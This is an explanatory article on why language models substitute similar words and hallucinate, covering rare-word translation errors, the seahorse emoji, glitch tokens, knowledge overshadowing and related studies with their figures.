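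The scores from this combined system show why equal lengths were not enough. "Chan" still had a slightly higher cosine with the ordinary internal vector than "Fauci" did, at 0.546 against 0.522. The new component tipped the result to "Fauci", with cosines of 0.150 for "Chan" and 0.762 for "Fauci". If the internal vector already points closer to the wrong name, the error arose in an earlier layer, and reducing the last layer's bias against rare words can't correct it.

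Neither team counted how many similar-word errors its method removed across a whole test set. BLEU rises with any improvement in wording, including better grammar, so the gains are only indirect evidence that the methods reduced substitutions. The individual corrections are more direct evidence, but the researchers picked them as illustrations.

### What has changed in translation

These systems used lists of whole words, while later ones normally split words into pieces. When Nguyen and Chiang repeated most of their experiments with word pieces, the ordinary system improved on nearly every language pair. Its score rose from 12.6 to 19.3 for Turkish and from 15.7 to 18.9 for Uzbek, although other details of the training also changed slightly. Fixing the vector lengths still added 0.9 to 3.7 points, so it remained useful even though word pieces helped with rare words.

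On English to German, which had far more training text, fixed lengths added 2.5 points on one test. Adding the dictionary-like component as well reduced the gain to 0.7 points. A direct link from source word to translation seems most useful for language pairs with little data, where the main network has seen each word only a few times.

Splitting words also changes where the model chooses between them. If a tokeniser cuts "Tunisia" into "Tun" and "isia", the model chooses between Tunisia and Norway at the first piece. But "Tun" also begins "Tunbridge" and "Tungsten", so its output vector reflects the combined frequency of all these words.

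Arthur's team and Nguyen and Chiang used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Translation has since moved to transformers, and increasingly to general language models trained on far more text. "Tunisia" is no longer a rare word for such a model, so a leading system is unlikely to confuse it with Norway in a simple sentence, but names of villages, minor officials and new products are still rare. Most current models standardise the scale of the internal vector before the last step, but they usually leave the output vectors free to differ in length. A common word can therefore still gain an advantage in the way the Fauci table shows, although new measurements are needed to find how large that advantage is in today's models.

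### The seahorse emoji

A model could have chosen the output vectors for "crimson" and "Fauci", but it has no seahorse emoji to choose, because none exists. In September 2025, users of ChatGPT and other chatbots found that when they asked for one, the chatbots often replied that it existed and then wrote a different emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) lists a horse face, a tropical fish, a dolphin and a spiral shell among the emojis they wrote. Some models produced one sea creature after another, with an apology or correction after each.

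The blogger Theia Vogel analysed the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) using the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the internal vectors of earlier layers to show which tokens the model would write if it stopped there. According to Spicker, Vogel found that the late layers contained something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". This kind of combination leads to the right symbol for a fish or a horse, but no output vector matches the one for a seahorse, so the last layer gives the highest score to the token whose vector is closest.

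The last layer's probabilities also don't show whether the best match is a good one. In an invented example, the internal vector has length 10, every output vector has length 1, and the only options are "fish", with a cosine of 0.60, "horse", with 0.50, and "dolphin", with 0.45. The logits are 6.0, 5.0 and 4.5, and "fish" gets 63% of the probability. If the cosines were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, each logit would be 3 points higher, but "fish" would still get 63% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

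The model corrects itself because each emoji it writes becomes part of the input for predicting the next token. When the text introduces a seahorse emoji but a fish emoji follows, a remark such as "no, wait" is a likely continuation, and so is another attempt. The next attempt also fails, because there is no seahorse emoji.

"The closest token" is a simplification, because many tokenisers build an emoji from several tokens that stand for bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, the four symbols that Spicker lists take four bytes each and differ only in the last one. A model that writes them token by token can therefore start with the same tokens for all four and choose the animal only at the end. The logit lens can follow this process only roughly because, as *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* notes, it is designed to pick out single tokens. It can more easily show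 that a layer contains the idea of a seahorse than how the model chooses one symbol over another.

The substitution starts with an earlier error, the model's false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel. One is that many people wrongly remember the emoji, and their comments are in the training data. The other is that models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have emoji, which is a reasonable guess. Someone did formally propose a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on the last layer.

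Spicker disagrees about how much knowledge matters here, arguing that the model's knowledge is correct, the fault lies in its list of possible outputs, and more factual training would not help. The behaviour of newer models counts against that. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* records a session in which six models answered the question, read each other's answers and voted. All six ended on "no", including Kimi K2.5, whose first answer was that the emoji was approved in 2018. The agreement is weaker evidence than six separate answers would be, since the models could influence one another. But no model can have gained the missing symbol. *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (Broni, 2026) lists a pickle, a meteor and a lighthouse among the additions it highlights from the September 2026 update of the emoji standard, but no seahorse. If models now answer correctly, they must have better information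 or make better use of it.

The wording of the question still made a difference. In another session, Opper asked what colour the seahorse emoji is, which implies that there is one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 replied that it doesn't exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash described a "vibrant orange" creature approved in 2021, and Grok 4.3 described a blue one with yellow accents. Kimi K2.5 gave 2018 as the year of approval in the first Opper session and 2022 in a later one, and used a squid as the seahorse emoji in yet another. The conflicting details suggest that the models made them up to suit the question. These single conversations show that the error persisted into 2026 in some models. They don't show how common it is now, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

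Spicker is right that the last step throws away useful information, and suggests that models should mark an output as exact or approximate. That could be valuable for more than emoji. A translator who writes "red" because the target language has no word for crimson can add a note, but a softmax layer only produces the next token. A raw score would be hard to interpret on its own, though, because a high logit can come from a long vector as well as from a close match, as the Fauci example shows. A program would at least have to compute the angle separately.

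### Tokens that a model has barely seen

The last layer doesn't always replace a poorly learned word with its nearest relative. If it did, the least trained tokens should be the clearest examples, but researchers studying OpenAI's GPT models found in early 2023 that they often aren't. They were grouping tokens by their embeddings when they noticed some odd ones, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "StreamerBot" and "guiIcon". Many of these were unusually close to the average embedding in GPT-J, an open model with nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-3.

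"SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of someone who posted in a Reddit forum where people count upward, one number per post. The name was probably common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the model. That would explain why the name had its own token but the model had almost no examples of it to learn from.

The researchers asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat such tokens. For "SolidGoldMagikarp" it wrote "distribute", for "guiIcon" it wrote "idiosyncrasy", and for "DevOnline" it wrote "dog". In other cases it said that it couldn't hear the user, or answered with an insult. A few replacements resembled the original. "Skydragon" sometimes became "Dragons", and "InstoreAndOnline" became words such as "Institute" and "Instruction", which share its first letters. But "distribute" isn't similar to a Reddit username in the way that Norway is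 similar to Tunisia.

Training helps to explain this. If a model keeps its embeddings and output vectors separate, the embedding of a token that never appears in training stays close to its random starting point. Training does change the token's output vector, but only by pushing it away from contexts in which other tokens were correct. The model then can't recognise the token in its input or easily write it. In models that use the same vectors for both purposes, such as GPT-2, those pushes also change the embedding, which may be why the odd tokens ended up close together.

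When the model has no usable information about a token, the rest of the prompt determines its answer. One user asked ChatGPT to repeat a limerick's opening line about "a Mechdragon from New Orleans", and it wrote "a person from New Orleans". When the user asked it to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7". Anyone would guess the same answers if the odd words were blanks. The model picked something that suited the position, much as the translation system did when it wrote "soccer", and did not use the missing word's meaning.

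To make a similar-word substitution, a model must therefore have learned something about the word. To write "Norway" for "Tunisia", the translation system had to recognise at least that the source named a country, or infer it from "I come from". Since the context alone would have been enough, this example doesn't prove that the vectors for the two countries were close. A better test would use a sentence that allows many kinds of answer, such as "I was reading about Tunisia". If the system still wrote the name of another country, the information must have come from the word itself.

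OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the discovery so that it no longer failed on these tokens in the same way, but new models can have new faulty tokens. Users reported one in the company's open model GPT-OSS-120B, for a Chinese phrase about a plant encyclopaedia. Researchers later identified it by analysing the numbers in the model's last layer, without having the model write anything. Developers could run such a check before releasing a model. It would not catch a word like "crimson" in the invented example, because that word's output vector is sensible but shorter than the rival word's.

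## Answers of the right kind that name the wrong thing

The translation system that wrote "Norway" for "Tunisia" replaced one country with another. Language models often make the same kind of error when they answer questions. A model that gets a film's original language wrong usually still names a language, and one that misidentifies a scientist names another scientist. Such answers are easy to believe because they are the kind of answer the question asked for. They also suggest that the model worked out part of the answer correctly and got the rest from somewhere else.

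### A sentence about Honda

A language model completed the sentence "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". When the prompt began with "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", the model answered "Japanese" instead. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used mismatches like this one to study how models put an answer together.

The test material came from ParaRel, a collection of facts written as sentences that end with the answer. It covers 39 types of relation, such as the original language of a work, the maker of a car and the continent a place belongs to. The researchers drew about 100 sentences from each type and put each one in front of each of some 27,600 questions, which made 106 million prompts. They ran these through Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Pythia (6.9 billion), all without the extra training that turns a language model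 into a chatbot. Only the most probable next token counted as the answer, and it had to begin with a capital letter, so the models had almost no way to decline.

The added sentence changed the answer in 38.3% of prompts for Llama-3, 48.0% for Mistral and 57.1% for Pythia. Measuring only accuracy would understate this effect. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3, because many of the answers were already wrong. For that model, 11.5% of prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one, 7.4% went from wrong to right, and about 19% went from one wrong answer to another.

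Cheng and colleagues call the process behind many of these changes class-based (mis)generalisation. The model takes the class of the answer from the question, here languages, and combines it with a feature from somewhere in the prompt, whether or not that feature is relevant. Honda comes from Japan, so the model combines "language" with "Japan" and answers "Japanese". If the question asks for a place instead, the same sentence about Honda tends to produce "Japan". When asked which continent Alpha Island belongs to, the model answered "Asia" after a sentence about Buddhism in an Indo-Greek kingdom and "Europe" after one about the Swiss Council of States. With neither sentence, it repeated "Alpha".

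Some of the changes are just copying. After "The mother tongue of Dominique Sanda is French", a model gave "French", a word already in the prompt, as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. But the Honda prompt contains neither "Japan" nor "Japanese", so the model must have supplied the country from what it had learned about Honda, applying correct knowledge to the wrong question. Occasionally the borrowed feature also fits the question, and the model gives a right answer for a bad reason.

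The researchers examined 500 answers to see how often the changes fit this description. Each answer ranked in a model's top three with the added sentence but outside its top ten without it, so the sentence had clearly promoted it. Of these answers, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the added sentence, 84.4% belonged to the class the question asked for, and 71.0% did both. The misses included "Korea" for a question about a continent and "Beach" after a sentence about the jazz musician Grant Green. Answers that used a feature of the sentence belonged to the right class 87% of the time, compared with 73% for the others.

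The 71% applies only to answers that an unrelated sentence had made more likely. It doesn't measure what share of a chatbot's ordinary mistakes arise this way, since few users mention a car before asking about a film. But real prompts contain other irrelevant material, such as earlier turns of a conversation or documents added by a search tool.

### The class forms before the answer

The logit lens shows what a model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer, which makes the two parts of the process visible. Cheng and colleagues applied it to Llama-3, which has 32 layers, with the Honda sentence and a question about the film *Tow Truck Pluck*. Up to about layer 15, the readings made no sense. For the next several layers, the top word was mostly "languages", which is the class of the answer but would make no sense as the next word. "English" was then the top word until the last layer,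 where "Japanese" overtook it.

Averages over 2,000 prompts showed the same order. Words for the class scored highest in the lower layers, and scores for the particular answers rose from about the middle of the network. Removing the irrelevant sentence left the class words' scores about the same. The Honda sentence therefore seems to affect only which member of the class the model picks.

This resembles the class-based model that Brown and colleagues built in 1992, which first predicted a word's class and then the word. They programmed the two steps, whereas Llama-3 developed something like them through training on next-token prediction. This two-step process helps to explain why the errors are so often sibling terms. If the class is settled early and a later layer selects the wrong word, the result is another language or country.

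The logit lens only shows what information a layer contains, so the researchers also interfered with the computation. Their method, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. The model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the words about Honda, which damages the information the model has about the car.
3. They repeat the damaged run but restore one saved vector, at one word and one layer. If "Japanese" becomes more probable again, that vector was carrying information about Honda.

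Repeating the third run for every word and layer maps the route the information takes. A second map, made by adding noise to the film's title, shows the route for the question. Information about the film began to move at around layer 8. Information about Honda reached the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its answer, from layer 17 onward.

Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave. When the answer came from the irrelevant sentence, that route's peak effect was 2.28 on the researchers' scale, against 1.10 for the question's route. When the answer came from the question, the peak effects were much closer, at 1.25 and 1.37. A model that answers "French" may therefore have come fairly close to answering "Japanese".

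Finally, the researchers took 1,000 prompts where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer and stopped the last position from drawing on that sentence in layers 17 and 24. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 cases and kept its old answer in 407. The average probability of the answer suggested by the sentence fell from 25.5% to 13.1%. Doing the same in randomly chosen layers lowered it by only 4.5 points. Layers 17 and 24 evidently carry much of the irrelevant information, but some of it must reach the last position another way, since 407 answers didn't change.

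Model size made little difference. The irrelevant sentence determined the top answer in about 24% of prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 and about 25% for the 8-billion version. Both models are far less capable than those of late 2026, and the researchers did not test chatbots, which developers train to answer the user's question.

### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

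The distraction can also come from the question's own words, rather than from outside the question as in the Honda experiment. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the open model OLMo was asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The model had answered the part about AI scientists and ignored the word "female".

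The paper's term for this is knowledge overshadowing. One condition in the question has such strong associations that the model answers almost as if the other condition were missing:

P(answer | both conditions) ≈ P(answer | dominant condition alone)

Someone who asks how medieval dyers made crimson might get an account of how they made red. The model's training data may include the right account, but far more of the texts about dyeing are about red in general.

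OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could search it, and they found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The count must have missed something, since OLMo's list also included Fei-Fei Li, a female AI scientist. In a different case, they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and OLMo named Albert Einstein. For that case, they counted 11,365 affirmative statements and 7,265 negative ones. A ratio of 1.6 to 1 seems too small to explain the error by itself, and a few striking examples can't establish a general pattern.

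The controlled experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained five models on invented facts, such as the year or place of a made-up event. For every example of a rare pattern, the training data had between 10 and 100 examples of a common one. They calculated a relative error rate by dividing how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. If these rates are 40% and 80%, the relative error rate is 50%. The division corrects for models that had not learned the common answer properly either.

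All of the right answers were in the training data. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters still had a relative error rate of 45.7% on the dates of events when there were ten common examples for every rare one, and 70.5% when there were 100. The rate for GPT-J, an older model, rose from 28.8% to 76.0% on places.

Seven months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into a formula. They trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control exactly how often each "fact" appeared. The relative error rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P, the number of common examples per rare example:

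R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Suppose the error rate is 20% at 10 to 1 and 50% at 100 to 1 (the figures are invented). Each tenfold increase in the ratio then adds 30 percentage points, so the formula predicts 80% at 1,000 to 1. It also predicts 110% at 10,000 to 1, which is impossible, so the error rate must level off. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, Llama-2 had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

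The formula depends on the ratio, not on how rare a fact is in absolute terms. A word like "crimson" could occur often enough for a model to learn all about it, and the model could still produce "red" instead because "red" occurs a thousand times as often. This is a different problem from the poorly trained embeddings of truly rare words, and adding a few examples would do little to solve it.

A similar formula holds for length. The researchers counted seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and only "singer" distinguishes it from a question about another famous North Korean. The relative length is therefore 7 divided by 1, or 7. One model completed the sentence with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The models made more errors when more shared text surrounded the deciding word. GPT-4o did this on a variation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a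 sealed box may be alive or dead. In a short question where the cat was dead before it went into the box, GPT-4o put its chance of being alive at 0%. When the question also listed the other contents of the box, GPT-4o put the chance at 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models overshadow more. This is the weakest of the three findings, because the comparison mixes model families that differ in more than size. Within one family, Pythia, the average rate in the 2024 experiments rose from 77.3% for the smallest version (160 million parameters) to 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). Most of that small rise came at the last increase in size.

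In a further test, the researchers fitted the formula to the models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict error rates for other models that they had trained on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were good, missing by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, so for a true rate of 50% a typical miss would be four percentage points. Nobody has yet checked the formula against the facts in a leading model's training data. That would require counting every way people have written about each fact, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

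Their remedy, called CoDA, compares a model's predictions with and without the word that it may be ignoring. Suppose the question is what medieval dyers used for crimson. An invented set of probabilities might look like this:

| Answer | Full question | "Crimson" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| madder (a plant that gives red) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| kermes (an insect that gives crimson) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

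Ordinary decoding would produce "madder". CoDA ranks the answers by the ratio of the first probability to the second, computed by subtracting their logarithms, and so picks "kermes". It excludes answers with less than a hundredth of the top answer's probability, because a nonsensical word could otherwise have the highest ratio.

On a set of questions designed to cause overshadowing, CoDA raised Mistral's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%, so the model still got about half of them wrong. The method also needs extra computation, because it hides different words in turn to find out which one the model is giving too little weight.

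### Two similar scientists

The overshadowing experiments used small models and mostly invented facts. In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested stronger models with questions about real people in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their test, Scientist QA, a model has to choose between two scientists with very similar careers. To find these pairs, a program removed the names from profiles linked to Wikipedia, compared the rest and kept the closest matches. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both people and added one fact that rules out exactly one of them. In the paper's example, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description is of an important physicist who also taught at a university, and the added fact is that he did *not* come up with special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity suggests Einstein.

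Each of the 2,925 questions in the final set came in two versions, one with only the two scientists' names and one that also included both profiles. The models had no access to web search. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model had the knowledge it needed.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
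|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |

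Knowing the facts did not guarantee that the model would use them when two similar people were both plausible answers. In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half of the errors. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. Knowledge still mattered, since Claude at low effort made errors on 19% of the questions where it knew both facts and on 40% of the rest.

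With more reasoning, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 182. Errors it made despite knowing both facts fell from about 424 to 66, and the others fell from about 275 to 116. This is consistent with reasoning helping a model recall facts it knows but would otherwise not apply. But GPT-5.2 barely improved, and Gemini got slightly worse. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because it helped write the questions.

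Overshadowing depends on more than how often a name appears, since models did not tend to pick the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues estimated fame from the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the questions that a model got wrong. GPT-5.2 at high effort erred on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous and on 13.5% when that scientist was not. One likely reason is that models have more information about famous people, which makes them easier to rule out.

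This doesn't refute the law of overshadowing, which concerns competing facts, not names. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong link between a person and a particular award, institution or field misleads the models. That would fit the law, but they couldn't count those links because they couldn't see the models' training data. Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the more frequent association wins if the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, but the deciding fact is in the prompt to shift that balance.

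The profiles removed nearly all the errors, which suggests that models can compare two people well when given the facts. A second test shows that supplying the facts doesn't always help. It consists of 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option conflicts with something the question states or implies. The paper gives a similar example, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

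### Errors with and without the knowledge

Scientist QA checks for knowledge by asking about each fact separately. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) rewords the same question instead. If the model answers any rewording correctly, the paper classifies the error as a semantic illusion. If the model answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it answers none correctly but says at least once that it is unsure, the paper counts this as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

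The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Moses is a sibling term for Noah, since both are figures from the Hebrew Bible, and he fits the sentence well enough that people overlook the swap. Confabulation is a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false memories, as some patients do without meaning to deceive anyone.

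Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on trivia questions with short answers. They reworded each question 30 ways without adding hints, and combined the rewordings with several instructions and settings for choosing tokens. The labels hardly changed after about ten rewordings. At that point, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty.

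The split changed when the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know". Semantic illusions then made up 64% of the errors, confabulations 4%, and expressed uncertainty 32%. So the models had been answering confidently in many cases where the invitation was enough to make them express doubt at least once.

How much knowledge a semantic illusion implies is debatable, because one right answer is enough for the label. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each try would get at least one right answer in 30 independent tries about 26% of the time. The median question in this group got the right answer on 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama, or about four or five out of 30. That is more than a 1% chance would produce, but a model that is right one time in six doesn't know the fact reliably. The share of confabulations is also only an upper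 limit on missing knowledge, since another rewording might produce the right answer.

The distinction predicts which remedies work. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Those that rely on a model's own uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that give the model outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. So rephrasing the question may be enough if the model has learned what crimson is, but a model that never learned it needs a dictionary or a web search.

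Both studies find that models often give wrong answers to questions they can answer in another form. Their percentages measure somewhat different things, and Kim and colleagues built their question set for the experiment, so the 62% is not an estimate for everyday use. They also did not sort the wrong answers by type. Presumably some were similar names and others were unrelated to the right answer.

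### Picking the wrong name from a text

A system can confuse similar names even when the answer is in a passage it has just read. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (January 2026) studied this in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* with ELECTRA-small, a model with only 14 million parameters that answers a question by marking a phrase in a text. The model chose exactly the right phrase 78.2% of the time on ordinary passages and 54.0% on AddSent, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose passages contain an extra sentence meant to mislead.

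The researchers attributed 625 of 2,089 errors (29.9%) to confusion between entities of the same type, such as one city for another or one year for another. A larger group, 40.4%, involved negation. The groups overlap, and the counts are not entirely reliable, because the paper's conclusion mentions 200 categorised errors instead of 2,089. AddSent's misleading sentences contain names of the same type as the answer, which makes this confusion more likely. The 29.9% therefore applies to a very small model tested on text designed to mislead it, and would be a poor estimate for other models or ordinary texts.

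The remedy is more widely relevant because it trains a model to tell siblings apart. A separate program finds the names, dates and places in each passage. If the answer is a date, the other dates become negative examples, up to five per question. Training then adds a penalty that is large when a wrong date scores close to or above the right one:

penalty = −ln( e^(score of right answer) / sum of e^(score) over the right answer and the negatives )

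In one of the paper's examples, a company was founded in 1998, a larger one acquired it in 2015, and the deal was completed in 2016. The question is when the acquisition took place. Suppose the model gives the right answer, 2015, a score of 4, 1998 a score of 5 and 2016 a score of 3 (the scores are invented). The added penalty is then about 1.4. If training raises the score for 2015 to 6 and leaves the others alone, the penalty falls to about 0.35. Ordinary training also rewards the right answer, but it spreads its corrections over every word in the passage, while the added penalty concentrates them on the few candidates the model is most likely to confuse.

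The researchers applied this contrastive training to a larger model, ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 88.4% to 89.9% on AddSent and from 90.0% to 90.7% on ordinary passages. Most of the improvement on AddSent had come earlier, when mixing misleading passages into the training data raised the score from 68.9% to 88.4%. The further gain of 1.5 points is small, so a few repeated training runs would help confirm it.

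Contrastive training also requires a person or program to supply the wrong alternatives. This is easy when the answer is one of three dates in a passage, because the other two can serve as the alternatives. A chatbot that answers from memory has no passage to take them from, so for a question whose answer is "crimson", the training data would have to include "red", "scarlet" and any other colour the model might substitute.

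## Why the same learning gives both correct and false inferences

The 1990s method used the same calculation to produce a sensible estimate for "crimson dress" and a wrong one for "crimson tape". Researchers have since asked whether current language models work similarly. If so, the learning that lets a model draw correct conclusions from new facts also leads it to false ones.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that both correct and false inferences come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts it learned from separate training texts. The term dates from 2023, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one named Pangolin that speaks German. When they then addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied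 in German.

### Parisians who speak French and Parisians who code in Java

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and split them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training text gave the first fact for all 100 people but the second for only four people in each group. The researchers took five open models that were already trained and trained them further on these 120 facts, a step called fine-tuning. They then tested whether the models would infer the second fact for the other 80 people.

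This test used five pairings. One matched cities with the languages people speak there. Another mismatched the same cities and languages, so that people in Berlin spoke French. The other three paired unrelated facts: country of birth and programming language, profession and disliked colour, and sport and taste in music. The disliked colours included crimson. If the four nurse practitioners whose disliked colour was known all disliked crimson, a model that followed the pattern would conclude that the other 16 did too.

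To score each conclusion, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them. Five were possible first facts, such as cities, and five were possible second facts, such as languages. A rank of 0 means the answer that fits the pattern was the most probable. The table shows the mean rank over three training runs.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
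|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo (7B) | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 (7B) | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A lower number means the model followed the pattern more closely. This makes its answers correct with the real languages, but Huang and colleagues count the same behavior as hallucination with the other four pairings.

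A model that put all ten candidates in random order would have a mean rank of 4.5. A model that had learned that the answer should be a colour, but not which one, would put the five colours first in random order, for a mean rank of 2.0. The second figure is the fairer benchmark because a model could easily learn that much, and 17 of the 20 results for the false pairings are below it.

A low mean also limits how many answers can have departed from the pattern, because each departure adds at least 1 to the total. Gemma's mean of 0.19 for countries and programming languages implies that its top answer followed the arbitrary pattern at least 81% of the time, but OLMo's mean of 1.84 for professions and colours is hardly better than choosing a colour at random. Qwen's mean of 4.55 has a standard error of 2.33, so its three runs must have differed widely.

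The models learned the true pairing much better than the false ones. Averaged over the five models, the mean rank was 0.04 for the real languages and between 0.6 and 1.9 for the other pairings. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real languages were easier because they agree with what the models had already learned. The figures may overstate how easily false links form in ordinary training, because the researchers tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training adjustment, and reported the one that gave the best rank on the test.

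A second experiment used 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. The researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and gave the sport for half of the people in training. Choosing among the sports at random would give a mean rank of 4.5. The models' means ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. Llama's mean of 2.29 is uninformative because its standard error is 4.26.

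The false conclusions may not be errors of reasoning. In the training text, all four people in a group whose programming language was known used the same one. A simple statistical rule that starts by treating five languages as equally likely would give the next person a (4 + 1)/(4 + 5), or 56%, chance of using it too. On that evidence alone, following the pattern is a reasonable bet. The reason to doubt it is outside knowledge that being born in Brazil doesn't determine which programming language someone uses. The models must already have had some of that knowledge, but fine-tuning often outweighed it.

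Accidental patterns like these are most common where data is scarce. If five programming languages are equally popular, two people from the same country will share one by chance 20% of the time, but four people will all share one less than 1% of the time. The training data will therefore contain exceptions to a false pattern about a country that appears often, but may contain none for a country that appears only twice.

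### Why training links the two facts

To explain why a few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to treat mathematically. It has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that sets how much the model draws on each input token. The input consists of a person, a relation such as "speaks" and an end marker. If the model always gives the person and the relation equal attention, the logit of each answer is the sum of two entries in a table W:

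logit(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

The entries for "speaks" raise the scores of all languages, and the entries for the person have to single out one of them.

The model computes this table from two matrices, or grids of numbers. The value matrix turns each input token into a list of features, and the output matrix turns the features into scores for the answers. Theorists often merge the two into a single matrix that holds the table directly. The merged version can represent the same tables but learns differently. In a test with 80 people in groups of four, the training data gave the second fact for one person per group. Both versions learned all the training facts, but only the one with separate matrices correctly inferred the missing second facts.

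The difference arises because many tables fit the training facts equally well, and training has to end up at one of them. The standard training method, gradient descent, reduces the error in small steps. In simple models like these, it tends toward the table with the smallest numbers overall that still scores every right answer above the wrong ones by a fixed margin, even without a rule to keep the numbers small.

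"Smallest" means something different for each version. For the merged matrix, it means the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, training keeps the entries of both small, which amounts to keeping the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of its singular values, small. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each with columns that are multiples of one another, and the singular values measure the patterns' strengths. A table in which people share a few patterns therefore has a smaller nuclear norm than one of similar overall size in which each person needs a separate pattern.

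Suppose the training text gives Alice's city and language but only Raul's city. In this invented example, each entry is the lead that the right answer has over its rivals:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" over other cities | 1 | 1 |
| "French" over other languages | 1 | x |

The training data don't specify x. The Frobenius norm of the table is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so the merged version makes no prediction about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²) for x between 0 and 1, and it is smallest when x is 1 and grows beyond that. The version with separate matrices therefore predicts that Raul speaks French as strongly as it predicts that Alice does. Learning about Alice has produced a feature that leads to both "Paris" and "French", and reusing it for Raul takes smaller numbers than adding a feature that leads only to "Paris".

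This calculation doesn't depend on what the second row means. If the row stood for "Java" over other programming languages, or "crimson" over other disliked colours, x would still be 1.

Huang and colleagues derive a general formula for the lead that an unstated second fact gets:

lead ≥ √(people per group with the second fact given / people per group without it), up to a maximum of 1

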